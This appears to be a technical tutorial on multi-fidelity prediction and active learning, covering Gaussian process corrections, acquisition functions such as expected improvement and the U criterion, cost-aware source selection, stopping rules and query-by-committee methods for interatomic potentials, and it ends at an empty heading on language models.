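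### When the correction is wiggly

Suppose the trusted function had an extra ripple, 3 sin(5πx), that the cheap function lacked. The ripple is zero at 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1, so the four trusted results would not change. The fitted predictor and its narrow uncertainty would not change either, but the predictor would be wrong by 3 at x = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Only more trusted runs can reveal the ripple, and they must be close enough together to trace it.

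Forrester and colleagues therefore add that the correction must be simpler to model than the trusted function. If it is just as complicated, learning it takes as many trusted checks as starting from nothing. In their larger example, an aircraft wing with four variables, the faster drag estimate took 0.6 seconds and the trusted one about 2 minutes. The two agreed on the general trend, but the best wing according to the trusted code went against that trend. Over five searches, the combined predictor still led to better wings than a trusted-only one, with an average of 106 trusted runs instead of 159.

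There must also be enough cheap runs to model the cheap function accurately. In *Some Considerations Regarding the Use of Multi-fidelity Kriging*, Toal compared a predictor built on ten trusted runs of the Branin function with combined predictors of equal cost, built on eight trusted runs and a varying number of cheap ones. With eight cheap runs, the combined predictor was usually much worse. In one such case, where the two functions were highly correlated, the model of the cheap function explained only about 30 per cent of that function's variation. With 30 cheap runs, it explained more than 99 per cent, and the combined predictor could beat the trusted-only one when r² between the two functions was above about 0.6. Toal recommends having more cheap results than trusted ones and spending between 10 and 80 per cent of the budget on the cheap check, a range that includes the running example's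 17 per cent.

### When one scale factor is not enough

The linear model fails if the right scale factor depends on the cheap result. For example, if the trusted result is the square of the cheap one, a cheap result of 2 needs a factor of 2 and a cheap result of 5 needs a factor of 5. Nonlinear autoregressive models replace the linear formula with a Gaussian process that takes both the design and its cheap result as inputs, so they can learn a curve. Deep Gaussian processes also fit all the fidelity levels jointly. Both need more trusted results than the linear model because they assume less about the relationship.

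A multi-task Gaussian process treats the cheap and trusted checks as two related tasks. In the simplest version, the correlation between a cheap result for one design and a trusted result for another is the correlation between the tasks multiplied by the similarity of the designs. If these are 0.9 and 0.78, the correlation between the results is 0.70. This approach doesn't require ranking the sources, which is useful when a simulation and a laboratory test have different weaknesses. But it assumes that the tasks are equally related across all designs.

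Neural networks are better suited to large data sets. A simple approach is to train one network on all the results, tag each result with the check it came from, and set the tag to "trusted" when making predictions. *Multi-fidelity learning in materials informatics* (2026), a review, describes a model of the forces between atoms that was trained this way and matched a trusted-only model with only about 10 per cent of the trusted data. Other networks learn the gap between cheap and trusted results. In a comparison on electronic band gaps, this gave the lowest errors, but it requires both cheap and trusted results for the same materials, and a cheap run for every new prediction. *Multi-fidelity Machine Learning for Uncertainty Quantification and Optimization* (Zhang and Alemazkoor, 2024) describes a network that learns the gap between coarse-mesh and fine-mesh simulations. The network takes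 a system's layout as an input, so small changes to the layout don't require retraining.

According to the review, adding a small data set from another calculation method made one band-gap network less accurate, so more sources are not always better. Most networks also give no reliable uncertainty estimate unless their developers add one, for example by measuring the disagreement within an ensemble of networks. Yi, Cheng and Bessa, in *Practical multi-fidelity machine learning* (2024), propose a compromise for large data sets that uses an ordinary network for the plentiful low-fidelity results and a Bayesian network, which provides uncertainty estimates, for the high-fidelity ones.

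### Trust that varies from place to place

A cheap check may be excellent for ordinary designs and poor for unusual ones. One remedy is to let the scale factor change with the design, as Le Gratiet did in 2012. The fused Gaussian process of 2026 also does this, with a scale factor that is a weighted sum of the design's dimensions. Nasr, Elham and Sheikh (2026), in *MAST*, avoid estimating a scale factor at all. Their method works as follows:

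1. Fit separate Gaussian processes to the cheap and the trusted results.
2. At each design with a trusted result, calculate the gap between that result and the cheap model's prediction. Fit a third Gaussian process to the gaps.
3. Correct each cheap result by adding the predicted gap, then blend it with the trusted-only model's prediction for the same design. Close to a trusted check, the trusted-only prediction gets most of the weight. Far from any trusted check, the corrected cheap result does.
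4. Fit a final Gaussian process to the trusted results and the blended ones, giving each a noise level that reflects the uncertainty of its ingredients.

When a cheap check costs a tenth as much as the trusted one and there is a single trusted result nearby, the weight on the corrected cheap result is the square root of the distance between the design being predicted and the one with the trusted result. With each dimension scaled from 0 to 1, the weight is 0.2 at a distance of 0.04 and 0.5 at a distance of 0.25. The weight grows with distance because predictions from trusted results alone are mostly guesswork far from the data. The formula gives a cheaper source less weight at the same distance, so it treats cost as a sign of quality, although cost often isn't one. Users can substitute their own measure of confidence.

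Nasr and colleagues compared their method with eight others on ten test functions and two engineering data sets, one on concrete strength and the other on car aerodynamics. The budget was equivalent to five trusted checks per dimension, and 70 per cent of it went to trusted checks, so the predictors had between 7 and about 80 trusted results to learn from. The table gives each predictor's average error as a multiple of the error of a trusted-only predictor with the same budget, so numbers below 1 are improvements.

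| Predictor | Problems improved, out of 12 | Best multiple | Worst multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear autoregressive, joint calculation | 3 | 0.29 | 3.47 |
| Linear autoregressive, level by level | 2 | 0.82 | 6.03 |
| Nonlinear autoregressive | 4 | 0.48 | 4.76 |
| Deep Gaussian process | 2 | 0.92 | 4.76 |
| Gaussian process with the level of check as an input | 8 | 0.29 | 1.48 |
| Ordinary network plus Bayesian network | 3 | 0.82 | 7.29 |
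| MAST | 10 | 0.37 | 1.19 |

Most of the combined predictors made things worse more often than they helped. The linear model did very well when one relationship held everywhere. On two such functions its multiples were 0.29 and 0.35, while MAST's were 0.69 and 0.64. MAST's advantage was that it rarely did much harm. The shortage of trusted data hurt the more flexible methods, and the table doesn't show how they would do with thousands of results.

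The exact ranking may not be reliable. Nasr and colleagues chose MAST's weighting formula partly because it performed best in their experiments. Le Gratiet proved that the two linear versions agree when every trusted design also has a cheap result, but here the cheap and trusted samples came from separate draws, and one version's error on the Branin function was three times the other's. So some of the differences in the table come from sampling or software rather than the models.

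With a few dozen trusted results, the linear model is a sensible starting point because it has few parameters and its failures are easy to diagnose. A more flexible model is worth adopting if it predicts held-out trusted results better.

### Testing the predictor before relying on it

Jones and colleagues test a predictor by leaving out trusted results and predicting them from the rest, and this works for a combined predictor too. With 50 simulations, an engineer can leave out a different ten in each of five rounds, so that every simulation serves once as a test.

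When a test hides an expensive result, whether it should also hide the low-fidelity result for the same point depends on how the predictor will be used. With Le Gratiet's five fine-mesh runs, hiding one fine result at a time gave a typical error of 0.0048, and hiding the coarse result for the same point as well gave 0.10. The real error at new points, most of which had no coarse run, was 0.038, so the first test was far too optimistic and the second too pessimistic. In the running example, every design has a surrogate score before anyone predicts its simulation result, so the test should keep the scores available.

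The predictor's stated uncertainty needs its own test, which is to count how many hidden results fall inside its intervals. If the errors follow a bell curve, a 90 per cent interval extends 1.645 standard deviations on either side of the prediction, and about 18 of 20 hidden results should fall inside their intervals. A sound predictor would capture 15 or fewer only about 4 per cent of the time, so a count that low suggests the intervals are too narrow. But a predictor whose intervals cover only 70 per cent of results would still capture 16 or more about 24 per cent of the time, so passing such a small test is weak evidence. Counting is safer than judging by eye from a plot, because the plotted bands can be wrong. Emukit's *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, a software tutorial that uses the Forrester functions, draws its bands at 1.96 times the variance instead of the standard deviation.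 This makes them too narrow wherever the standard deviation is below 1 and too wide wherever it is above 1.

Good average coverage can hide poor coverage in some regions. If the intervals cover 98 per cent of results for four fifths of the designs and 58 per cent for the rest, overall coverage is 90 per cent. Coverage should be measured separately for the high-scoring designs, since those are the ones somebody may build. The hidden results should also come from a random sample of the designs that the predictor will be used on, not just those that a search picked.

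Coverage does not measure usefulness, because a predictor that gives every design the batch average and a very wide interval also passes. A better overall measure is the probability density that the predictor assigned to each hidden result, which is high only when the prediction is both close and confident. Nasr and colleagues averaged these densities, while the materials review recommends monitoring their logarithms along with coverage. Logarithms are safer because a confident miss has a density near zero, which barely lowers a plain average but makes the logarithm very negative.

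The last comparison should be with a predictor that ignores the cheap data but has the same total cost. In the running example, scoring all 1,000 designs costs as much as ten simulations. For each hidden group of ten, the engineer can therefore fit the combined predictor to 30 simulations and all the scores, and the trusted-only predictor to 40 simulations. Each predictor then costs 4,000 units. If the combined predictor is no more accurate on the hidden results, spending on the surrogate was no better than spending the same amount on more simulations.

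## Choosing the next check by expected gain and cost

The combined predictor's best guesses and standard deviations are enough to decide which design should get the next expensive check. The procedure is a loop:

1. Fit the predictor to all the results so far.
2. Score every possible next check with an acquisition function.
3. Run the check with the best score.
4. Add the result to the data and refit.
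5. Stop if the budget has run out or a stopping rule applies. Otherwise go back to step 2.

### The main acquisition functions

In the formulas below, μ is the predicted result for a design, σ is the standard deviation of that prediction, and higher results are better.

The simplest rule is to check the design with the largest variance, σ². This ignores μ, so it suits estimating an average rather than finding the best design.

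Expected improvement is the average amount by which the result would beat the best one so far, counting any shortfall as zero:

expected improvement = (μ − best) × Φ(z) + σ × φ(z), where z = (μ − best)/σ.

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z.

The upper confidence bound is μ + κσ. A larger κ, which the user chooses, sends more checks to uncertain designs. Theorists like this rule because they can prove limits on how far the search's final design falls short of the best one. But *A Fused Gaussian Process Bandit Framework for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* points out that earlier proofs for searches with a low-fidelity source relied on restrictive assumptions, such as a known limit on the gap between low-fidelity and high-fidelity results.

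Information gain per unit of cost is

(uncertainty now − expected uncertainty after the check) / cost of the check.

The expectation is an average over the results that are possible under the predictor. Chaudhuri and Willcox give a general form of the formula, in which the uncertainty can be about any quantity the user wants to know, such as a failure probability. Max-value entropy search, a version for searches, measures uncertainty about how good the best design is. The formula applies equally to low-fidelity and trusted checks, because a low-fidelity run can reduce uncertainty even though it can't confirm a new best design.

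### The aim decides the choice

When each design has to pass or fail, the usual score is

U = |μ − threshold| / σ,

the distance of the prediction from the pass mark in standard deviations. The next check goes to the design with the smallest U. Echard and colleagues introduced the rule in 2011. As *Meta-models for structural reliability and uncertainty quantification* (2012) explains, a small U means that the prediction is close to the threshold, or very uncertain, or both. If the predictor's errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the predicted verdict is wrong is Φ(−U). This is 50 per cent at U = 0, 16 per cent at U = 1 and 2.3 per cent at U = 2.

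Suppose the pass mark is 100, the best simulated design so far scored 118, and three designs are waiting.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted score μ | 120 | 104 | 90 |
| Standard deviation σ | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Expected improvement | 3.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Upper confidence bound, κ = 2 | 130 | 120 | 98 |
| U | 4 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Chance of a wrong verdict | 0.003% | 31% | 0.6% |

Someone looking for the best design should simulate A, which has a 66 per cent chance of beating the current best of 118, compared with only 4 per cent for B. But A is nearly certain to pass, so simulating it would barely help with pass or fail decisions. For those, the simulation should go to B, because its predicted pass has a 31 per cent chance of being wrong.

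Choosing the design with the largest variance would also select B, but this rule often disagrees with the U rule. For example, it would select a fourth design with a predicted score of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, even though that design will almost certainly fail. The upper confidence bound is highest for A unless κ is above 5.3, when B's larger uncertainty outweighs its lower prediction.

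One weakness of U is that it depends only on a ratio. A design with a predicted score of 100.4 and a standard deviation of 0.8 has the same U as B, but B's true score could be much further from the pass mark. The main alternative, expected feasibility, accounts for this difference. It sets a band of two standard deviations on either side of the pass mark and calculates how far inside the band the true score will lie on average, counting scores outside the band as zero. Expected feasibility is 9.1 for B and 0.9 for the other design. *REAK* (2020) reports that searches using expected feasibility tend to approach the true failure probability faster, while those using U tend to meet their own stopping rule sooner.

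### Choosing between a cheap run and an expensive one

In the running example, every design already has a surrogate score, so the loop only has to choose which designs get the full simulation. Suppose the engineer can also run the simulation on a coarse mesh, using 10 units of the budget. B's variance is 8², or 64. A full run uses 100 units and removes all of that variance, or 0.64 per unit. If a coarse run removes 30, it removes 3 per unit, almost five times as much.

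But the coarse run leaves a standard deviation of 5.8, and repeating it won't reduce that because it gives the same result each time. To settle B's verdict with U of at least 2, the coarse result would have to put the prediction about 12 points from the pass mark, and the chance of that is about 8 per cent. Otherwise, the engineer has to do the full run as well. The coarse run costs a tenth as much as the full one, so doing it first lowers the expected cost of settling B only if it has more than a 10 per cent chance of making the full run unnecessary. It may still be worth doing if it also improves the predictions for many similar designs.

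A rule based only on uncertainty per unit of cost can therefore keep choosing low-cost runs and never reach an answer. Pehlivan Solak, Di Fiore and colleagues (2026) reported a case of this in *Robust Active Learning for More Efficient and Reliable Paths to Optimal Design*, where they adjusted 14 features of a ship's hull to reduce water resistance. Their trusted check was a fine-mesh calculation, and they also used a coarse-mesh one that cost 0.57 times as much. Each method had a budget worth 100 fine runs, including its initial sample. One method first chose the most promising design, then the mesh that contributed more uncertainty per unit of cost. After the initial sample it made about 81 coarse runs and no fine ones, and it hardly improved on its initial designs. A search that used only fine runs cut resistance by 6.7 per cent.

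Their own method cut it by 9.0 per cent. It values a design by how much it might improve on the best fine result, divided by the full cost of getting a fine result there. At a new design, that cost is 1.57 times the cost of a fine run alone, because the predictor also needs a coarse result there. The method does the coarse run alone first only when its result could plausibly rule the design out, meaning that the design would fall more than 36 per cent behind the best alternative if the coarse model's uncertainty were left out. The threshold is 36 per cent because that is the coarse run's share of the full cost. The reduction is notable given that a coarse run costs more than half as much as a fine one, but it comes from five runs per method on a single problem.

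*On Some Tunable Multi-fidelity Bayesian Optimization Frameworks* (Manoj, Georgiou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler safeguard. The method chooses the next design using only the trusted prediction. It runs the cheap check if no existing cheap result lies within a set distance of that design, and the trusted check otherwise. This stops cheap runs from clustering around one design. The distance equals the ratio of the cheap check's cost to the trusted check's, so a cheaper source gets more runs. In tests that included models of chemical reactions, the method gave users consistent control over the number of trusted runs and still found good solutions efficiently.

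### Finding a failure boundary with several sources

*mfEGRA* (Chaudhuri, Marques and Willcox, 2019) is a method for finding the boundary between conditions where a system works and those where it fails. It chooses the design and the source in two stages.

1. Find the point with the highest expected feasibility, using the combined predictor's estimate of the trusted result.
2. For each source, work out how a run at that point would be expected to change the predictions at a large sample of other points. Give changes near the boundary more weight, add them up and divide by the cost of the run. Use the source with the highest total.

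Step 2 measures change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the bell curve that the predictor currently assigns to a point and the one it would assign after the run. For Gaussian processes, the expected divergence has an exact formula, so step 2 is quick to calculate. According to Chaudhuri and Willcox, this second stage can follow any single-source acquisition function.

*Contour location via entropy reduction leveraging multiple information sources* (Marques, Lam and Willcox, 2018) introduced CLoVER, an earlier method that chooses the point and the source together. For each point, CLoVER calculates the probabilities that the true value lies below, inside or above a narrow band around the threshold. The entropy of these probabilities is zero when one outcome is certain. CLoVER averages the entropy over all points and selects the run expected to reduce this average most per unit of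 cost. Choosing jointly takes more computing, but it can find a point where a low-cost run is especially informative, which a two-stage method would miss if it had already chosen another point.

Both studies used the same two-dimensional test function, with two lower-fidelity sources that used 0.01 and 0.001 as much of the budget per run as a trusted check. mfEGRA used the equivalent of 26 trusted checks to reach an error of 0.1 per cent in the failure probability, compared with 48 using the trusted source alone. CLoVER used a median of 18.1 by the time it stopped, compared with 38.0 for the same algorithm without the lower-fidelity sources. The totals for mfEGRA and CLoVER aren't comparable, because the studies measured them up to different points. Marques and colleagues also compared six acquisition functions that used only the trusted source on a version of this problem. The median number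 of runs ranged from 33 to 50, the maximum allowed. CLoVER needed 38 with only the trusted source, so adding good lower-fidelity sources helped more than any change of acquisition function.

The savings were smaller for a more realistic problem, estimating the failure probability of an acoustic horn, where Chaudhuri and colleagues needed the equivalent of 19 full runs instead of 25, a saving of 24 per cent. They attribute the smaller saving to the computation needed for each run of the approximate model, one fortieth of a full run. But in the one search for which they give counts, all 76 approximate runs together took less computation than two full runs, so this can explain only a little of the difference. Both searches also started with ten full runs, which left little computation to save. Variants that chose points from a fixed random sample saved 45 and 48 per cent.

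CLoVER did especially well on a chemical reactor model in which only one quantity varied. It had to find the value at which the reactor switches from steady operation to oscillation. The full model took between 500 and 3,000 times as much computation as the simplified one. After two initial runs of each model, the algorithm ran the simplified model 11 times across the range, then the full model twice near the critical value, then the simplified model eight more times to look for other boundaries. It located the critical value with four full runs in total.

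### Constraints

The highest-scoring design may be too heavy or too weak to use. If checking weight or strength is also expensive, a second predictor can estimate the chance that a design meets the limit. A common approach multiplies expected improvement by this chance. If design A has a 30 per cent chance of meeting the weight limit, its score drops from 3.2 to 0.96. A design with an expected improvement of 1.5 and a 90 per cent chance then ranks higher, with a score of 1.35.

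Zanjani Foumani and Bostanabad (2025), in *Constrained Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Automatic Stop Condition*, object that this approach usually needs at least one acceptable design to start from, which is hard to find when there are many dimensions. It also ignores how badly a design breaks the limit, so it does little to guide the search towards acceptable designs. They instead give an ordinary acquisition score to any design predicted to meet every constraint. Any other design is scored by the negative sum of its predicted violations, which moves the search towards smaller violations. They fit a separate multi-fidelity predictor for each constraint because the limit may fall in a different place in the low-fidelity source.

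They then divide every score by the cost of the check. This usually ranks cheap checks higher, but it ranks expensive ones higher when the scores are negative. For example, a predicted violation of 5 scores −5 on a check that costs 1 and −0.05 on one that costs 100. The formula as written therefore ranks the expensive check higher when every design appears to break a limit.

### Running checks in batches

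A computing cluster can run several simulations at once, and a laboratory may test a whole tray of samples each week. Filling such a batch with the designs that have the highest individual scores is a poor approach, because those designs are often nearly identical.

One solution, called the Kriging believer, is to choose the best design, pretend that its result equals the prediction, refit the model, and choose the next. Suppose a design similar to A has a predicted score of 119.8 with a standard deviation of 5, and its prediction error has a correlation of 0.9 with A's. Its expected improvement is 3.0, almost as high as A's. Once the engineer pretends that A has scored 120, the similar design's standard deviation falls to 2.2 and its expected improvement to 0.8. The second place in the batch can then go to a less similar design. When the real results arrive, they replace the pretend ones.

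A search over continuous dimensions has infinitely many possible checks, so an engineer can either score a large random pool of points or use an optimizer to look for the highest score anywhere. Yeh (2026), in *Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis*, compared these approaches on searches for failure boundaries, using 11 problems with 2 to 100 dimensions and fixing the main comparisons in advance. Choosing batches from a pool with the Kriging believer met the stopping rule with fewer trusted checks than the best optimizer in all four comparisons that could separate them. When points were chosen one at a time, the pool was never significantly less accurate than the optimizers. An engineer with a list of 1,000 designs already has a pool and can score them all.

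Batches that mix low-fidelity and trusted checks are harder to plan because the algorithm has to choose a source for each check. Chaudhuri and colleagues left this problem open in 2019.

### When to stop

Most searches stop when a fixed budget runs out. Wang, Wang and Wei (2026) point out in *Regret-Based (ε,δ)-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization* that this can waste checks and gives no guarantee about the quality of the result. For searches that use the upper confidence bound, they derive a rule that stops the search only when the best design found is, with a chosen probability, within a chosen distance of the best possible one.

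Another approach is to stop when every remaining check costs more than its expected gain is worth. In the example, simulating A costs 100 units and should improve the best score by 3.2 points on average. If the buyer values each extra point at 20 units, the expected gain is worth about 60 units and the search should stop. At 50 units per point, the gain is worth about 160 units and the search should continue.

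Xie, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization*, study this rule for checks whose costs vary. They add the money spent to the value lost by missing the best design, and prove that, with a suitable acquisition function, the expected total is no higher than that of stopping after the first check. This is a weak guarantee, but they report that many other combinations of acquisition function and stopping rule fail to meet it in practice. On 35 tasks of choosing settings for training machine-learning models, their rule ranked among the best three of seven on between 21 and 28 tasks, depending on the price of computing and the acquisition function, compared with the 15 expected by chance. On two of three data sets in another benchmark, simpler rules did better, including one that stops after five checks without improvement.

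The price-based rule can also stop a search too soon, because a predictor fitted to a few results changes a lot with each new one. Xie and colleagues therefore don't let any rule stop a search during the first 20 evaluations. In the running example, that would be 40 per cent of the full simulations.

Other rules stop the search when its answer changes little from round to round. In *Probabilistic Assessment of Rare Transient Instability Events via Kriging-based Active Learning Framework* (2026), a study of power systems, the search stops when the last few estimates of the failure probability are close together. Zanjani Foumani and Bostanabad stop theirs when the predicted best score has barely changed for ten rounds. They had to loosen their threshold from 0.01 to 0.5 for a problem with 20 dimensions, so the rule isn't fully automatic. Their method had the lowest cost on all five test problems,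 but its rivals always ran for 60 rounds, so part of the saving came from stopping earlier rather than from choosing better checks. An estimate can also stop changing because the search keeps returning to the same region.

For pass or fail questions, the classic rule is to stop when U is at least 2 for every candidate. *Active learning for structural reliability* (2021), a survey and benchmark, describes this as extremely conservative, because one doubtful candidate can keep the search going when the estimate of the overall failure rate is already accurate. For expected feasibility, the usual rule is to stop when the highest value falls below 0.001 (*AK-MCS-C2*, 2026). But expected feasibility has the same units as the score, so switching from metres to millimetres makes this threshold a thousand times stricter.

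A less demanding rule estimates the error by adding up the chances of a wrong verdict over all candidates and dividing by the number predicted to fail. Yeh stopped a search when this estimate was at most 2 per cent in two consecutive rounds. If 200 of the 1,000 designs are predicted to fail, the chances must add up to 4 or less.

All these pass-or-fail rules rely on the predictor's own standard deviations, which can be far too small in a region the search has never visited. Yeh's tests included systems that can fail in several ways, each with its own failure region. One optimizer left at least one region badly estimated in 59 of 60 runs. Across all the methods, 198 runs had this fault, and every one underestimated the failure probability. Most ran out of budget without meeting the stopping rule, so the user at least had a warning. The other 17 met the rule with estimates between 0.38 and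 0.89 of the true value. Thirteen of those 17 had chosen their points from a pool, the approach Yeh otherwise recommends.

Yeh advises checking whether the search has covered every failure region, however its points were chosen. A few random checks can easily miss a small region that the search also missed. Ten random simulations, for example, have only about a 10 per cent chance of hitting a region that contains 1 per cent of the designs. An engineer who knows several ways a part could fail should therefore run at least one trusted check near each of them before accepting the result.

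## Choosing what to check by disagreement between models

Disagreement within a group of models, called a committee, can reveal doubtful candidates that a single predictor's standard deviation misses. This method works with neural networks and language models as well as Gaussian processes, but training takes several times as long as for a single model. It can't reveal errors that all the members share.

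### What query by committee proves

The simplest example that Seung and colleagues analysed is finding a hidden threshold between 0 and 1, where each label shows whether a chosen point is above or below it. The threshold might be the wall thickness at which a part becomes strong enough to pass. After a few tests, it must lie between the thickest part that failed and the thinnest that passed. The committee's members are guesses drawn at random from that interval, so a large committee splits evenly near the middle, and a test there halves the interval. Ten such tests shrink the interval to 1/1,024 of its original length. Most random tests fall outside the interval, where the answer is already known, so the same reduction takes about 2,046 random tests on average.

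Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997), in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, proved a more general result for a committee of two:

1. Draw an input at random from those that occur in practice.
2. Pick two rules at random from all the rules that fit every label so far.
3. If the two rules give the same answer, skip the input. If they differ, request the label and drop every rule that contradicts it.
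4. Stop after a long unbroken run of skipped inputs.

The proof requires each query to provide at least some fixed amount of information on average. The number of labels then grows only logarithmically as the permitted error shrinks, so halving the error adds a roughly constant number of labels, although it roughly doubles the number of inputs the algorithm has to screen. Freund and colleagues showed that, for one family of geometric rules, a query provides an average of at least 0.672 bits out of a possible 1, however many dimensions the problem has.

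They also showed that choosing the most informative query isn't enough. Suppose steel and aluminium parts have separate thresholds. A learner could halve the set of possible rules with every test of a steel part and learn nothing about aluminium. Query by committee avoids this because it draws its inputs from those that occur in practice. Once the steel threshold is nearly settled, the committee's two rules rarely disagree about steel, so most queries concern aluminium.

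These results assume that labels contain no errors, that the true rule is among those considered and is drawn from a known probability distribution, and that the algorithm can sample at random from all the rules that still fit. Under these conditions, the true rule is like another randomly chosen member, so the chance that a member is wrong about an input equals the chance that two members disagree about it. This equality is not guaranteed for networks trained in practice, because they may all differ from the truth in the same way.

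The advantage can also take a while to appear, which matters to someone who can run only 50 simulations. In Seung and colleagues' other example, a committee of two perceptrons, which are simple classifiers, did hardly better than random choice while there were few labels.

### Committees for atomic forces

Computational chemists often use committees to train models of the forces between atoms. The trusted check is a quantum-mechanical calculation, and the cheap check is a neural network that predicts the same forces much faster. *Active Learning of Uniformly Accurate Inter-atomic Potentials for Materials Simulation* (2018) set out a cycle of exploring, labelling and retraining. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *DP-GEN*, turned it into a software package and used it to build a model of copper:

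1. Train four networks on the same quantum results, changing only the random numbers that set their starting values.
2. Use the current model to simulate moving copper atoms, and record the arrangements of atoms (structures) that occur.
3. For each atom in a structure, calculate the standard deviation of the four predicted forces. The largest value in the structure is its disagreement score.
4. Accept the prediction if the score is below 0.05 electronvolts per ångström (eV/Å), a unit of force. Discard the structure if the score is 0.20 or more. Treat anything in between as a candidate for the quantum calculation.
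5. Run the calculation on a random selection of the candidates, add the results to the training data and start again.

For example, if the predictions for the most disputed atom are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 eV/Å, the score is 0.11 and the structure becomes a candidate. Zhang and colleagues use forces because a force reflects conditions around one atom, while a local failure may not show up in the energy of the whole structure. They discard the structures with the highest scores because these are probably unphysical, for instance with atoms too close together. Such structures are common in early rounds, when a poor model drives the simulation, and a simulation driven by a better model would not reach them.

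Over 48 rounds, the simulations produced 25 million structures, of which 7,646, or 0.03 per cent, were checked with the quantum calculation. The final model predicted that removing an atom from a copper crystal takes 0.99 eV, and the quantum calculation gave 1.02 eV. The model also did well on crystal arrangements that the search had not explicitly explored. But successive structures in a simulation are very similar, so the small share checked partly reflects repetition. Zhang and colleagues compared their model with an older formula for the forces, but not with a network trained on 7,646 randomly chosen structures.

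The lower threshold largely determines how many quantum calculations are needed. Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin (2026), in *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials*, review more than 70 studies, including one in which Podryabinkin and Shapeev varied such a threshold. Their score measured how far a structure lay outside the training data, with any value above 1 counting as outside. Raising the threshold from 1 to 11 cut the number of quantum calculations from 3,712 to 397. The typical force error stayed at about 0.015 eV/Å, although the largest error rose.

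The upper threshold is harder to transfer to other problems. A part design that the committee's models disagree strongly about may be impossible to build, or it may be very good and unlike anything in the training data. Testing directly for impossibility is safer. One method in the review prefers structures with high uncertainty but penalises those with implausibly high predicted energies.

### Comparisons with random choice and declared uncertainty

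Choosing by disagreement doesn't always beat choosing at random. Khan, D'Souza and Choyal (2026), in *Active Learning Strategies for Efficient Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials Across Diverse Material Systems*, trained five small networks to predict a material's formation energy. They started with 30 labelled materials and added 15 at a time until they had 105. For iron, the average error was 0.251 eV per atom when they chose by disagreement and 0.233 when they chose at random. For carbon, the figures were 0.278 and 0.262. Both differences were statistically significant. The differences for silicon and titanium oxides were not.

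Taking one material from each of 15 clusters for variety was significantly better than random choice only for titanium oxides, where it cut the error by 11 per cent. Even there, every method's predictions were worse than guessing the average. The study is small, with five repeats per method, and its models predict energies from summary descriptions of materials rather than forces from atomic positions.

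In *Pretrained Model Representations as Acquisition Signals for Active Learning of MLIPs*, Varga-Umbrich, Surana and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison on chemical reactions, starting from a network already trained on other molecules. One method fine-tuned three copies of the network and chose the structures on which their energy predictions differed most. Another used a single copy and treated two structures as similar if small changes to the network's parameters would affect both energy predictions in similar ways. It then chose structures unlike those already labelled, favouring large groups that the labels had not covered. The table shows how many fewer rounds of labelling each method needed than random choice to reach the same error, averaged over three data sets.

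| Error measured | Committee of three | Single network |
|---|---|---|
| Energy, root mean square | 5% fewer | 38% fewer |
| Force, root mean square | 13% fewer | 28% fewer |
| Energy, mean absolute | 13% more | 27% fewer |
| Force, mean absolute | 2% more | 8% fewer |

Both methods reduced large errors more than typical ones, and root-mean-square error gives large errors extra weight. The single-network method chooses structures for coverage, but a smaller test used its similarity measure in a Gaussian process and picked the structures with the largest predicted variance. This approach gave the lowest force errors, while the energy committee gave higher force errors than random selection. Each result averages only two runs, and all the networks had the same design.

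Other results favour committees. Chepkasov and colleagues describe a study of crystal defects in which disagreement among six large pretrained models had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the true energy error and 0.70 with the true force error. But in several other comparisons the correlation was weak, and in at least one case random choice produced a better model. Chepkasov and colleagues attribute such failures to selecting extreme or distorted structures that have little to do with the model's eventual use. A committee is therefore worth testing against random choice on the problem at hand, using a small part of the budget.

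When each member also states its own uncertainty, the two signals can point to different candidates. Mohammadi (2026), in *An ensemble-based approach for multi-fidelity emulation and adaptive sampling*, combines four Gaussian processes that make different assumptions about how smooth the trusted function is. Members that fit the data better get more weight. The variance of the combined prediction is

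average variance declared by the members + variance of the members' predictions around their average.

Suppose the four members have equal weight and predict scores for two designs. For design A, they all predict 100, each with a standard deviation of 8, so the declared part of the variance is 64 and the disagreement is 0. For design B, they predict 94, 98, 102 and 106, each with a standard deviation of 3, so the declared part is 9 and the disagreement is 20. A rule based on total variance checks A, because 64 is more than 29. Mohammadi's rule uses only the disagreement, so it checks B.

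In Mohammadi's examples, choosing checks by total variance put them in gaps in the data and at the edges of the design space, while choosing by disagreement put them where the function bent sharply or changed abruptly. On a two-dimensional test function, choosing by disagreement took about 14 trusted runs to beat the accuracy of 20 runs spread evenly in advance. Mohammadi doesn't compare the two rules' errors, so it remains unclear which is better.

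The theoretical argument for the rule is also incomplete. It relies on an identity:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − disagreement.

For a given level of error among the members of an ensemble, their average prediction is more accurate when they disagree more. Checking where disagreement is greatest therefore makes sense only if the members' errors also tend to be larger there.

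### What a committee cannot see

Suppose each of five ensemble members has errors that average zero with variance v, and the errors of any two members have a correlation of 0.8. Then 0.8v of the variance is common to all five and 0.2v is specific to each member. The common part shifts every prediction by the same amount, so the variance among the predictions is only 0.2v on average. Averaging the five predictions reduces the specific part to 0.04v but leaves the common part unchanged. The average has an error variance of 0.84v, more than four times the average variance among the predictions.

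If each member's error variance v is 100, a typical member's error is 10 points. The members' predictions have a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, but the error of their average has a standard deviation of 9.2 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, a 90 per cent interval based on the members' spread would contain the truth only about 58 per cent of the time. A coverage test on hidden trusted results could reveal this shortfall. If the errors were independent, the committee would be too cautious, because the variance of its predictions would be v while the error variance of its average would be only 0.2v. Adding members with similarly correlated errors barely helps, since the average of even 100 members would have an error variance of 0.802v.

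Understating every error by the same factor does little harm when choosing checks, because the ranking of candidates stays the same. The choice gets worse when the error shared by all members varies between candidates. Suppose the members of a committee share an error of 10 points on one design and their predictions have a standard deviation of 2, while on another design they share an error of 1 point and the standard deviation is 4. Selecting by disagreement would send the second design for checking, although the committee's average is typically wrong by about 2 points on that design and about 10 on the first.

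### Shared errors of language models

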